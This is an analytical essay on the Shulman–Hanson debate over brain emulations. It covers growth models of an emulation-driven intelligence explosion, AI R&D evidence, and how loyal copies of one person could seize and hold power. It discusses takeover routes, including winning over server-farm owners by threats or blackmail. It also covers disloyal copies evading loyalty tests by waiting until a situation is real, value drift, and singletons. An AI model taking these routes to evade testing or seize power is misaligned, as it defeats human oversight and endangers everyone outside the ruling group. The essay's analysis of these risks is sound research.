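The workforce is h × e, and each researcher adds one researcher-year to s every year:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run and did not choose a formula for e. A simple choice is e = c·s^α, where c is a constant and α measures how well research pays off. A 1% increase in s then raises e by α%. If the project starts with research stock s₀ and workforce R₀, the time it takes to reach any larger s is

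t = (s₀/R₀) × [(s/s₀)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

When α is exactly 1, the formula is t = (s₀/R₀) × ln(s/s₀) instead.

Suppose the project has done 10,000 researcher-years of work when it switches on the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. The ratio s₀/R₀ is then one year.

| α | First doubling of s | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until e is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 198 years |
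| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | 1.6 years |

At α = 0.5 the workforce keeps growing, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At α = 1 the two effects cancel out and the doubling time stays constant. At α = 1.5 each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. The solution diverges at two years, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

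Ten times as much hardware multiplies R₀ by ten and divides every time in the table by ten. At α = 1.5 the solution then diverges after 73 days. With this formula for e, more hardware makes progress faster but never turns slowing growth into accelerating growth, whereas Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in hardware over the level needed for steady doubling would produce an immediate explosion. People outside the project might not care whether growth is slowing or accelerating, because with a million researcher-equivalents instead of 10,000, the first doubling at α = 0.5 takes three days and a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes two years.

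In every case, growth ends when e reaches its ceiling. Each emulation needs some minimum amount of computation and memory, and once the project reaches that minimum, the workforce stays the same size until somebody builds more chips. The last column shows when the project would reach a ceiling of 100 times the starting efficiency. Memory requirements may keep the ceiling low for a faithful emulation, though distillation would raise it if it worked.

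### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no E in it, and it assumes that each hour of research makes the entire workforce more efficient at once, with no time for testing or installing anything. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this assumption matters a great deal. He finds that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, which is the time for one trip around a feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. He thinks a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once the generation time could shrink no further.

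Adding a generation time to the α = 1.5 case keeps the workforce finite. If the project puts a new version into service once a month, the workforce is about 550 times its original size after two years. With one new version a year, it is about 11 times. A six-month sanity test at k = 5 would set the generation time at a little over a month, so slow emulations would not delay this loop much unless they needed longer tests or new hardware.

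The equation also assumes that a million researchers working for a day achieve as much as 2,700 working for a year. Economists usually allow for crowding by raising the size of the workforce to a power, λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 3/4, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times faster.

Trammell doubts that any fixed power holds for very large workforces, because a project can usefully employ only so many researchers at any given time. Better tools for dividing up and recombining work would raise that limit. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. He suggests giving increasingly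 large groups of AI agents the same research problem to see at what point extra agents stop helping.

### When the loop starts, and who supplies the hardware

Shulman thought the loop would start when running an emulated engineer became cheaper than hiring a human one. A project could then run one engineer at high speed while she learned an unfamiliar field, and then make as many copies of her as its hardware could run. He argued that a few thousand people, many of them less able, would have been making good progress just before this point, so a far larger and better workforce should make much more, even with diminishing returns.

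That point is some way off, since emulated thought would now cost about 40 times as much as a senior professional's. If it fell to the break-even cost of $200 an hour while chips still cost $2 an hour, each researcher-equivalent would need about 100 H100s. The 10,000 researchers in the example would need a million H100s, or 2.5% of the world stock forecast for the end of 2026. Shulman expected a government that handed over a large share of its server farms to get many millions of copies at once, but on these figures the entire world stock would run the equivalent of only about 400,000 people.

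Shulman thought any major state would nationalise a private project once it discovered one. A firm that escaped notice could raise money by selling music, games and books online without revealing who made them. Or it could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms, and win them over with promises, threats or blackmail. To prove that it had succeeded, it could have an emulation running at a thousand times human speed produce a complex original text as soon as someone asked. Any chatbot can now do that, and an emulation that wrote books for sale would have to compete with much cheaper AI. Nationalisation now looks like the more plausible of Shulman's routes.

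Hanson thought the argument rested on an economic confusion. Selling a product for more than it costs to make brings in wealth, but other people with wealth can invest in research too. The real cost of using an emulation in-house, he said, is the rent someone else would have paid for it. Yudkowsky replied that the leading project pays wholesale prices for its researchers while everyone else pays retail. Shulman added that while only one project knows how to make emulations cheaply, its research money goes much further than anyone else's. James Miller pointed out that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed.

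Much of this depends on whether the leader rents out its emulations. If it does, rivals can hire the same researchers, so Hanson is right. Otherwise, even a rival with plenty of borrowed money still has to hire humans.

### Hanson's case for slower gains and shared ideas

Shulman was answering *Emulations Go Foom*, a post by Hanson from the same day. In it, the first project to produce a sane and cooperative emulation tries many shortcuts to make it cheaper, checking each time that the emulation is still sane. Hanson expected the project to cut the cost easily by several orders of magnitude, because the first emulation would probably copy the brain in more detail than it needed to. He expected most of the savings to come from many small improvements, which would soon become hard to find.

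Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked. He argued that people who could achieve that efficiency could also upgrade the emulated minds, and then the scenario would no longer be about ordinary humans running fast.

In Shulman's equation, Hanson's view means that e rises steeply at first and then levels off. That could still be alarming, because a project with 10,000 emulated researchers that finds an easy thousandfold saving would have the equivalent of ten million before further savings become hard to find. But the project might need most of the easy savings to get from its first, extremely expensive emulation to one that costs less than an engineer. The loop would then start at about the point where progress becomes hard. Whether the easy savings come before or after the loop starts makes a large difference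 to the outcome, and neither Hanson nor Shulman gave much reason to expect one over the other.

Hanson also argued that rivals would share in the gains. He expected many leaks, and thought that success would depend on thousands of small production details and on relations with suppliers and regulators. If every project learns from the others, s is a common stock of knowledge, so everyone's emulations get cheaper and no project gets far ahead.

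Hanson's example was Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart correctly saw that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools, and that a team focused on doing this could become very productive, but his own team did not come to dominate computing. Hanson expected emulations to speed up the whole world economy, which would then settle into a faster growth rate. The example applies less well to a secret government project than to a company, which has to show customers what it sells.

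### Evidence from AI research

Nobody can measure α for emulation yet, so the best recent evidence comes from AI software. Economists call the equivalent number for software r, the returns to research effort. It equals α if crowding has no effect.

Chan and colleagues report estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, high enough for growth to accelerate. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

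The estimates are uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The average estimate of λ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers appears to more than double the rate of progress, which is the opposite of crowding. This may be because the estimates include some of the effect of the enormous growth in computing power over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high.

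Returns in the economy as a whole are far lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate for 1930 to 2015 that corresponds to an r of about 0.32. If emulation research were that hard, the project in the example would need more than 20,000 years to become a hundred times more efficient.

Emulation is software, which is a reason to expect a value closer to the one for AI. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, partly because of cheaper hardware. But AI developers can replace an old model with any new one that does the job, while an emulation project has to keep the same person working. It could therefore use many of the methods that made AI cheaper only through distillation.

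Emulations would have a clear advantage over present AI, which does not yet seem to help AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to raise research productivity by 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from using AI, a figure that is probably too high. Spread over the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025, even that gain comes to only about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger.

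Part of the shortfall exists because people still have to do the research tasks that AI cannot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that reduces the share of tasks only humans can do. A good emulation of a researcher could do all her thinking from the first day, so Shulman's loop needs only efficiency gains.

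A shortage of computing power might slow the loop even if labour were plentiful, because researchers need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between chips and staff from how four AI companies divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, many cheap researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops their progress.

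Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from one model and about zero from another. The first uses raw computing power. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, which kept growing. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. They don't say which model is right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some support to the second, more pessimistic model, since it finds that many efficiency gains in AI may depend on ever more computing power.

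The second model may fit emulation less well than it fits AI. Human brains stay the same size, so full-size experiments get cheaper by the same factor as emulation does. Experiments would still compete with researchers for chips, because testing a modified emulation for six subjective months uses about as much computing as running a researcher for that long. But if a project set aside half its hardware for tests, the times in the table for Shulman's model would only double.

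## How copies of one person could take and hold power

A project with a big research lead has better designs than anyone else and perhaps a lot of money, but neither gives it control. Its emulations run on computers in buildings that other people guard and supply with electricity, and a frightened government could send soldiers to switch them off. To rule, the project would need workers to replace the people it depends on and some assurance that those workers would stay loyal. It would also need ways to make everyone else obey and to stop rivals from building their own emulations.

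Human rulers depend on other humans, who can change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman co-wrote, notes that some coups succeed because the army or security forces launch them or stand aside. A ruler whose soldiers and police were all copies of one well-tested loyalist might not face that risk. Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms explains how such a workforce could arise and why it might outcompete emulations who each want to survive.

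### Cheap workers and saved states

Copying makes skilled labour cheap because an employer has to train only one worker. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage in any job that emulations do is the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training a police officer costs $1 million, the training cost per copy is $100,000 for ten copies and $1 for a million.

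Speed also reduces the number of managers an organisation needs. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. One person running 21 times faster could do the work of the top 21 bosses and would spend far less time in meetings. At five times human speed, about the limit for present chips, one emulation could replace the chief and her four deputies. This arrangement would appeal to a dictator, who would need to trust fewer senior people.

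Shulman notes that people's output varies a lot because they get tired, distracted and bored, and do no work while asleep. A project could save an emulation's state regularly, work out when she was at her best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short job came up. It would delete the copy afterwards and use the hardware for another. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. On a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job required. The project would then save that copy's state and run new copies from it to do the separate pieces.

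The hardware could probably handle this. An emulation fills the memory of thousands of chips, but the chips can all load their shares at the same time. At a gigabyte a second, filling an 80-gigabyte chip takes 80 seconds, or about 2% of an hour-long job.

Shulman expected larger gains from experiments on training. The project would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

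A rough calculation shows how quickly this might raise output. If the different ways of training produce workers whose output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 1,000 copies would be about 6.5% better than average. Ten rounds would raise output by nearly 90%, provided that the tests measured real differences and the gains kept adding up. With a million copies in each round, the best would be about 9.7% better than average, so a small project could get most of the benefit. Some of the methods might work only on the person the project tested them on, in which case a group of her copies would keep that advantage even if rivals learned the methods.

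### Testing loyalty and preventing drift

Copies started from the same saved state begin with the same motives, so the project can test some and apply the results to the others. Shulman mentions psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that testers who are at least as capable as the copy can find and remove any clue that would reveal a test. But testers can't stage every situation. Simulating ten years in office would take a lot of computing power, and a disloyal copy could wait until she was sure her situation was real.

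Tests also have statistical limits. If a copy resists 1,000 staged temptations, her testers can be 95% confident that she would give in to fewer than about 0.3% of temptations of that kind. If a million copies each faced one real temptation, up to 3,000 might still give in. The copies might also all give in together, because an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others. A human army has some protection against this because its soldiers differ. Yudkowsky warned about emulations going insane in the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, and he expected them to do it "in the same way".

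Even a copy who starts out loyal may change with experience, a problem called value drift. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing her with a fresh one from the same saved state. The replacement wouldn't remember what the deleted copy learned, so on a long task she could spend much of her time reading notes left by earlier copies.

*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that constantly resetting every mind would make competent action impossible, so it proposes that fresh copies supervise the experienced ones and retest them from time to time. For an important decision, the group could start several copies from the original state, brief each differently, and compare their answers. A majority vote among copies removes random drift, but not drift they all share.

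Frequently replacing copies would work better for enforcing a group's rule than for the research that gave the group its lead. A guard or censor can do useful work with little memory of last week, while a scientist or spy needs years of accumulated knowledge.

### Who would agree to deletion

Shulman's scheme needs people who will accept deletion, and he thought some already would. He cited a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death on the same question. On the more direct question of replacing a brain with a digital emulation, only 27% chose survival and 54% chose death.

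Both questions are about whether a person survives as her own successor, which doesn't quite match the case of a deleted member of a superorganism, who leaves behind copies that split off from her earlier, perhaps that morning. Someone who believes that deletion is death may still accept it for a cause. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country and might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could carry on her projects. The people running a project need only a few such volunteers and can choose them from a large population, so the majority view matters little.

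He also gave a reason why even a selfish person might want her copies to be unselfish towards each other. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into B and C. She cares about both equally, but if B later cares only about himself, he may harm C. A therefore has a reason to make sure, before she splits, that B and C will care about each other.

### How competition favours superorganisms

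Suppose an hour of an emulation's work is worth $50 and renting the hardware to run her for that hour costs $10. Her owner makes a $40 profit, so he runs more copies, and other owners do the same. The extra workers push wages down and the demand for computers pushes hardware rents up until the two meet, say at $20. An emulation with no savings then earns just enough to rent the hardware she runs on.

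At that point a new lineage arrives that is 5% more productive, so its work is worth $21 an hour. Its owner can offer $20.50 an hour for computers on which the old lineage earns only $20, so the new lineage replaces the old one. A 1% advantage would have the same effect more slowly. Shulman expected saved states and experimental training to give superorganisms a much larger advantage, so that they would make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

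It is unclear who would pay for the experiments, since an improved worker who copied herself without limit would drive her own wage down to the cost of hardware. Patents might help, but emulated labour would make up so much of business costs that firms would be strongly tempted to pirate it. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their copies, which would keep their wages high without help from a court.

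A government could forbid all this within its borders, but it would risk falling behind. If one country's economy doubles every four weeks and another's every five, and they start out equal, the first will be six times as large as the second after a year. Shulman expected cautious countries either to drop their rules or to come under the influence of countries that had none. The rules would also be hard to enforce. Hanson told Gizmodo that businesses would evade a high minimum wage by hiding copies.

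The pressure depends on how fast the economies grow. Hanson thought an economy able to make workers in factories might double every month or even every week. But it would have to double its stock of chips and power stations just as often, and a chip factory now takes years to build. So in the first years of emulation, a country with strict rules would probably fall behind much more slowly than in this example.

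### Why deterrence might fail

In Shulman's war example, each of two powers could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. One power consists of people who each want to survive, and the other is a superorganism.

For an ordinary citizen, call the value of carrying on in peace L and the value of living after a victory V. She has one chance in ten of surviving, so an attack makes sense for her only if

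0.1 × V > L

Victory would have to make her life ten times as valuable as it is now, and hardly any prize could do that.

A member of the superorganism makes a different calculation, because she cares about the group's aims and expects deletion soon anyway. If the group loses nine copies in ten, it still has their saved states. It builds new hardware with what it captured and returns to its old size after about 3.3 doublings, which takes about 13 weeks if the population doubles every four weeks. Shulman thinks the group would regard the loss as no worse than its daily routine of deletion and replacement.

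A rival might still deter the group by threatening something it does value, such as its chip factories, power stations or stores of saved states. The example assumes that the surviving tenth of the copies can rebuild, and that no third country attacks while they are weak. If retaliation might destroy the whole group, its members have as much reason for caution as anyone who cares about a cause.

Fast emulations might be especially vulnerable to physical attack. Hanson calculated that people running 256 times faster than humans would have to be within about 60 km of each other to hold a virtual meeting without noticing a delay. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could wipe out a population packed into a handful of cities. Backups elsewhere would preserve the people but not the computers they run on.

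Deterrence would also still work on any biological leaders. In the national project that Shulman described in 2008, a government runs the copies, and death would be permanent for the politicians in charge. The example applies fully only if the copies make the decisions themselves, or if the leaders have emulated themselves and accept deletion.

Hanson objected in 2008 that Shulman imagined everyone preparing for total war. He said nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while firms and nations would adopt emulation for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way of producing things. Shulman replied that he didn't think peace was impossible, but that an arms race with a winner-take-all technology in sight required either treaties with inspection, which he preferred, or trust in the leading developer's motives.

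### Joint inspection teams

The copying that makes the war example alarming could also make treaties easier to enforce. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. They want to ban a dangerous technology, so each needs to inspect the other's laboratories, but an inspector with full access could also spy.

His solution has several parts:

- Each inspection team contains copies from both sides.
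- The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects its members from tampering. All of them can check the cameras and other sensors that feed it.
- Every member has a separate way to warn the outside world of a violation.
- Messages out of the team are short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
- The states regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, which erases what they saw.

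A team of uploaded inspectors that sent out only one message a day, either "compliant" or "violation", would send 365 bits a year. That is about 46 bytes, far too little to contain the plans for a weapon. No human inspector can guarantee that such plans won't leak, because she remembers what she saw when she leaves.

Some old arms control problems remain. Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about, and the inspected country may control the computers they run on. If it can feed them false pictures or tamper with the chips, readable code is little protection. The two sides would need hardware they both trust, but Shulman doesn't explain how they would get it.

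As more states joined, the teams would watch more of the world's population, and the arrangement could grow into a singleton. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a related route. States that disagree could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would address the fear that one side will break its promise once it is stronger, but only if every side could verify the systems' real goals.

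Shulman concluded that superorganisms raise one existential risk and lower another. They make a singleton easier to form, so a singleton with bad aims becomes more likely. Police copied from the same saved states could serve a liberal democracy or a permanent tyranny. But a singleton could also end unlimited competition between emulations. If a risky alteration to the mind raises productivity, competitors who refuse it lose their hardware to those who accept it. After many such alterations, the population might have nothing left that earlier people would have valued. Space colonists might likewise use almost all the resources they found to spread faster. A group of superorganisms could agree to stop this competition, and Shulman thought they would probably want to.

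He worried that competition might change the emulations' values before they agreed. So he suggested selecting and training the earliest emulations for benevolence, in the hope that they would form the superorganisms.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson started from the view that, in both biology and human organisations, shared values are strong on small scales and weak on large ones. The parts of one brain have more closely aligned goals than the members of a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. He would expect successful large systems to have more shared values if such values were easy to maintain.

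Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that anyone could easily copy into every part of a large system. He thought values might instead be mixed up with everything else a mind knows. As different parts of a system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson also argued that people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly, for example because they know different things. Even if closer sharing proved worthwhile, he expected organisations to grow only somewhat larger than they are now.

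Regularly replacing copies from one saved state also reduces innovation. Suppose one copy becomes an expert in chip design and another in finance. There may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both skills. A group that allows only one version has to pick the copy that does best on average, who may be much worse than the specialists in their own fields.

Hanson also doubted that anyone could make people more loyal without losing something else, perhaps mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped humans to work in loyal teams. He had put it more bluntly in 2008, asking whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. He expected profit-seeking projects to scan people who would stay sane and earn high wages, and thought such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal.

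His final argument was that emulations could get most of Shulman's gains through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't grow enough on their land, and societies managed this without asking them to love their competitors. An emulation can even agree to the terms of her life before it begins, including when it will end. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, so applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

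In an example from Hanson's 2012 talk, a plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy works for two hours, and then all but one end. The survivor enjoys the rest of the day and remembers a life of two-hour working days. The plumber uses short-lived copies on a large scale without needing to care about any cause beyond his own comfort. Copies who don't want to end could retire at a thousandth of normal speed, which would cost very little.

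### Who would enforce the contracts

Shulman had already raised a problem with contracts in a post the day after *Emulations Go Foom*. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice living in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and cheaper copies of Bob, who know the language, are about to replace them. The Alices have agreed to leave when they can no longer pay. Shulman asked whether they would leave peacefully, since they are numerous, capable and about to die, and most other emulations expect the same to happen to them. If owners had a way to make emulations obey, he argued, a government could use it to run a loyal population and build a singleton.

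Hanson answered that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and great inequality, mostly without totalitarian rule. He listed cheaper precautions, such as fitting an emulation's body with a device that can track and disable it. Owners could also introduce new models gradually, which would make it hard for rebels to act together, and avoid housing copies together if they would become obsolete at the same time. They could train the same person in several skills, so that her line of copies would continue if one skill became obsolete. He compared these measures to repossessing a car and did not see how they would lead to a world dictatorship.

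Shulman then asked Hanson for the probability that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use such methods to establish a singleton. Hanson gave no number and said Shulman needed to make the case for his model of how a world regime would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed one, but explaining it would take several posts.

Hanson's argument is more convincing for ordinary markets. The plumber example shows that short-lived copies don't require a superorganism, and Shulman's paper doesn't estimate the cost of keeping a million copies loyal. Superorganisms could dominate through competition alone only if their extra productivity exceeded that cost, and nobody has evidence on either.

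### If one group is far ahead

The comparison changes if one group is much faster than everyone else, because property rights and trade contracts limit a group only while courts and police are strong enough to enforce them against it. Shulman noted in 2008 that a firm could offer absurdly high interest on money borrowed to fund an intelligence explosion, but that its creditors would have to rely on its honour once it succeeded.

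The loss of innovation also matters less when the group has a large speed advantage. Suppose allowing only one version of a worker cuts the group's rate of discovery by 90%. A group that would otherwise make discoveries a hundred times faster than its rivals would still be ten times faster. A group with only a fivefold advantage would make discoveries half as fast as its rivals.

The group needs loyal copies only in the army, the police and the inspectorate. Everyone else can hold different values and carry on farming and trading. The modest gain in cooperation that Hanson granted to copies might be enough for a ruling group with weapons that nobody else could match. The later discussion of races between projects covers the possibility that nanofactories would supply such weapons.

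Hanson's remark about twins, on the other hand, gets stronger with speed. At a thousand times human speed, a six-month lead lasts 500 subjective years, and few governments have held together that long. A group of copies could avoid quarrels by resetting its members often, but they would then forget the research that kept them ahead. At five times human speed, six months is only two and a half subjective years, and a disciplined team could probably stay together for that long. A slower group can therefore expect to stay united, but it has less subjective time to use its lead.

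Hardware limits what either kind of group could do. Shulman imagined enough loyal copies to assign one to each of a country's other residents. Even if emulated thought cost no more than a senior professional's, the world's AI chips would run only enough copies to watch a country with Iceland's population. Ordinary AI could do much of the routine watching, but the regime would then also depend on that AI's loyalty.

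*AGI and Lock-in* makes a stronger case for holding power than Shulman's paper makes for taking it, but starts from an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. That institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. With loyal workers who far outnumbered everybody else, it could carry out the surveillance this requires. It could first make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to learn how to last longer. The authors are less sure that it could prevent drift, since they can't rule out every source of it.

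An existing state could get closest to that position without a large speed-up. It already has territory, weapons and a police force, and its rulers often worry most about the people who run them. At the same professional-level compute requirement, 1% of the world's AI chips would run the equivalent of about 4,000 people. That is too few to watch a population, but perhaps enough to fill the senior posts in the army and security services with copies of one trusted officer. A state that did this would be much harder to overthrow from within, though it would still have to deal with other nuclear powers.

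## Why rule by emulations might be unfriendly

An emulation gets its values from a human being, which is the best reason to hope that rule by emulations would be tolerable. A designed AI might care about nothing that people care about. An emulation of a kind woman would already want children to be fed and promises kept, without anyone having to work out how to program those wishes. For this reason, many people who worry about AI have hoped that emulations would arrive first.

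The reasoning works for an accurate copy of a decent person that has only recently started running. An emulation that ruled would have to stay decent for much longer, possibly while engineers altered its mind and nobody could refuse it anything.

### The person in the scanner

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, in countries including Russia, Germany and China. The men who ran those governments had human brains, so an emulation could copy a human brain perfectly and still be disastrous, as a perfect emulation of Stalin would be.

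Even if a project avoids scanning someone like Stalin, its early volunteers may be unusual. Scanning will probably destroy the brain at first, and it may fail, so it will attract people who take risks lightly. A project that wants to improve its emulations by trial and error also needs someone who doesn't mind making damaged copies of himself. Either trait would be a concern in a ruler. Scanning the preserved brains of people who have already died would give the project more candidates, but it could not interview them first.

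Power might also corrupt a person who was well chosen. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested this using games played for money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Leaders could choose options that raised their own pay and lowered the group's total. Those with more followers and more options did so more often. Honest people behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The games involved small sums, so they are weak evidence about ruling the world, but they suggest that testing people's character before giving them power is not enough.

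Caplan is more hopeful about selection. Reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em* for Econlib, he argued that employers would mostly copy "humble workaholics" who serve without complaint, and that such emulations would pose no serious threat to humanity. This is a good answer to the fear that emulations would revolt, but it doesn't address the danger from their owners, since obedient, hardworking emulations would be very useful to a would-be dictator.

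### Small errors in the copy

Small chemical differences can change a person's character a good deal. Han Brunner and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1993 on a Dutch family in which several men had mild intellectual disability and were prone to impulsive aggression, including arson and attempted rape. The researchers traced the condition to one changed letter in the gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline.

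Chemical changes in adults matter too. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. Among those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, 17% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying or binge eating, compared with 7% of the others. Male meadow voles are normally promiscuous, but they began to prefer a familiar partner after Miranda Lim and colleagues (2004) added receptors for the hormone vasopressin to part of their forebrain.

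An emulation with the wrong receptor density in one region could therefore have all the original person's memories but be less loyal to her friends. Most of Weintraub's patients developed no such problem, though, and people usually remain recognisably themselves through illness and ageing. Much depends on whether the errors are random. If a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs and each is wrong by a random 10% or so, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.1%, but if the program makes every input 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high.

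Errors in plasticity are harder to catch because they grow. Suppose the program makes one type of synapse 0.1% too strong each subjective day, and the error compounds. After a week those synapses are 0.7% too strong, which an interview would probably miss. After a year they are 44% too strong, and after ten years they are 38 times as strong as they should be. Real brains have processes that weaken synapses that have grown too strong, so the program would need to reproduce those processes accurately too. An upload with such errors could convince her family in the first week that she is the same person, but be unrecognizable to them a few years later.

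The obvious remedy is a long trial before the emulation has any power. Ten subjective years at five times human speed would take two years and, at the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour, cost about $700 million, which a government could afford. But the result would be hard to interpret, because everyone changes over ten years. Comparing several copies would not reveal drift they all share, and if scanning killed the original person, the testers couldn't compare the copies with her either.

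### What machine learning adds

Where researchers lack measurements, they can train the missing parts of a model until it behaves correctly. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this for part of a fruit fly's visual system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They knew the wiring but not the properties of the cells and synapses, so they adjusted those properties through training until the network could detect motion. Many of the simulated cells then responded much as real ones do. But the team trained 50 versions, and training did not produce the same solution in all of them.

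A human emulation would have far more gaps if, as Zanichelli and colleagues expect, no one ever records a whole human brain's activity cell by cell. Developers might fill those gaps with substitutes, because it is easier to find a mechanism that does a job than to find the one a human brain uses. The resulting emulation might match a person closely for thirty seconds, the length of the recordings that trained it, and then slowly diverge as its substitute learning rules changed it, possibly becoming more capable as well as less human.

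Training also weakens the tests. If engineers adjust an emulation until the original person's friends recognise it, their recognition is no longer independent evidence that the copy is accurate. Engineers could keep some tests out of training. They could also train each cell type only on recordings from cells of that type, which would keep the substitutes closer to biology. Neither precaution would help much with behaviour that appears only after years.

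The most plausible way to make an emulation run very fast on ordinary chips is distillation, which replaces all the brain's workings with learned ones. So the emulations most able to outpace everyone else may also be the least likely to have human values. A slow, detailed emulation is more likely to have them, but it gives its owners much less of an advantage.

### Ten thousand years in a decade

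An accurate copy of a decent person that governed for ten calendar years at a speed-up factor of 1,000 would live through 10,000 subjective years. People have farmed for only slightly longer than that. Nobody knows how a brain that evolved to last less than a century would handle so much experience. It might run out of room for new memories, or settle into habits that nobody could argue it out of. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible as they gain experience, and to retire and be replaced by fresher ones.

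To a ruler running a thousand times faster than a human, the outside world would seem almost frozen. A biological adviser's ten-second pause before answering a question would feel like nearly three hours, and a day's wait for a reply to a letter would feel like 2.7 years. The ruler could slow down to talk, but it would lose its lead while doing so, which would give it reason to talk less and less.

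The best human evidence on long confinement covers much shorter periods than an emulated ruler might live through. In the Mars-500 experiment, six carefully selected men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft near Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues (2014) found that one of them reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and that two accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. An emulated ruler could have more company and better surroundings, but at a speed-up of 1,000 it would live through 520 days in about half a day of outside time.

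Speed matters because a faster mind has more subjective time in which its aims could change. If a mind has a 0.1% chance of changing its aims significantly each subjective year, it has a 95% chance of getting through 50 years unchanged, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. A ruler running at five times human speed would experience 50 subjective years in a decade, so on known hardware the problem looks like that of an ordinary long-lived dictator.

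Caplan applied the same reasoning to a whole society of emulations. Hanson had argued that emulations would leave biological humans their property for much the same reason that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Everybody relies on the same legal and financial institutions, and an attack on one group would threaten those institutions. Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance of it happening would be around 40% per human year.

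His figure implies about a hundred generations a year. With 25-year generations and a speed-up of 1,000, there would be 40 generations a year, and the annual chance would be 18%. At five times human speed, it would be 0.1% a year, or about 5% over half a century. The 0.5% chance per generation is only an illustration, and a society that had respected property for fifty generations might be less likely to stop doing so in the next.

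Running emulations in groups would help with loneliness, and the groups could be small, since most foragers managed with small bands. Periodic resets would undo the accumulated changes, but they would also erase the experience gained since the last reset.

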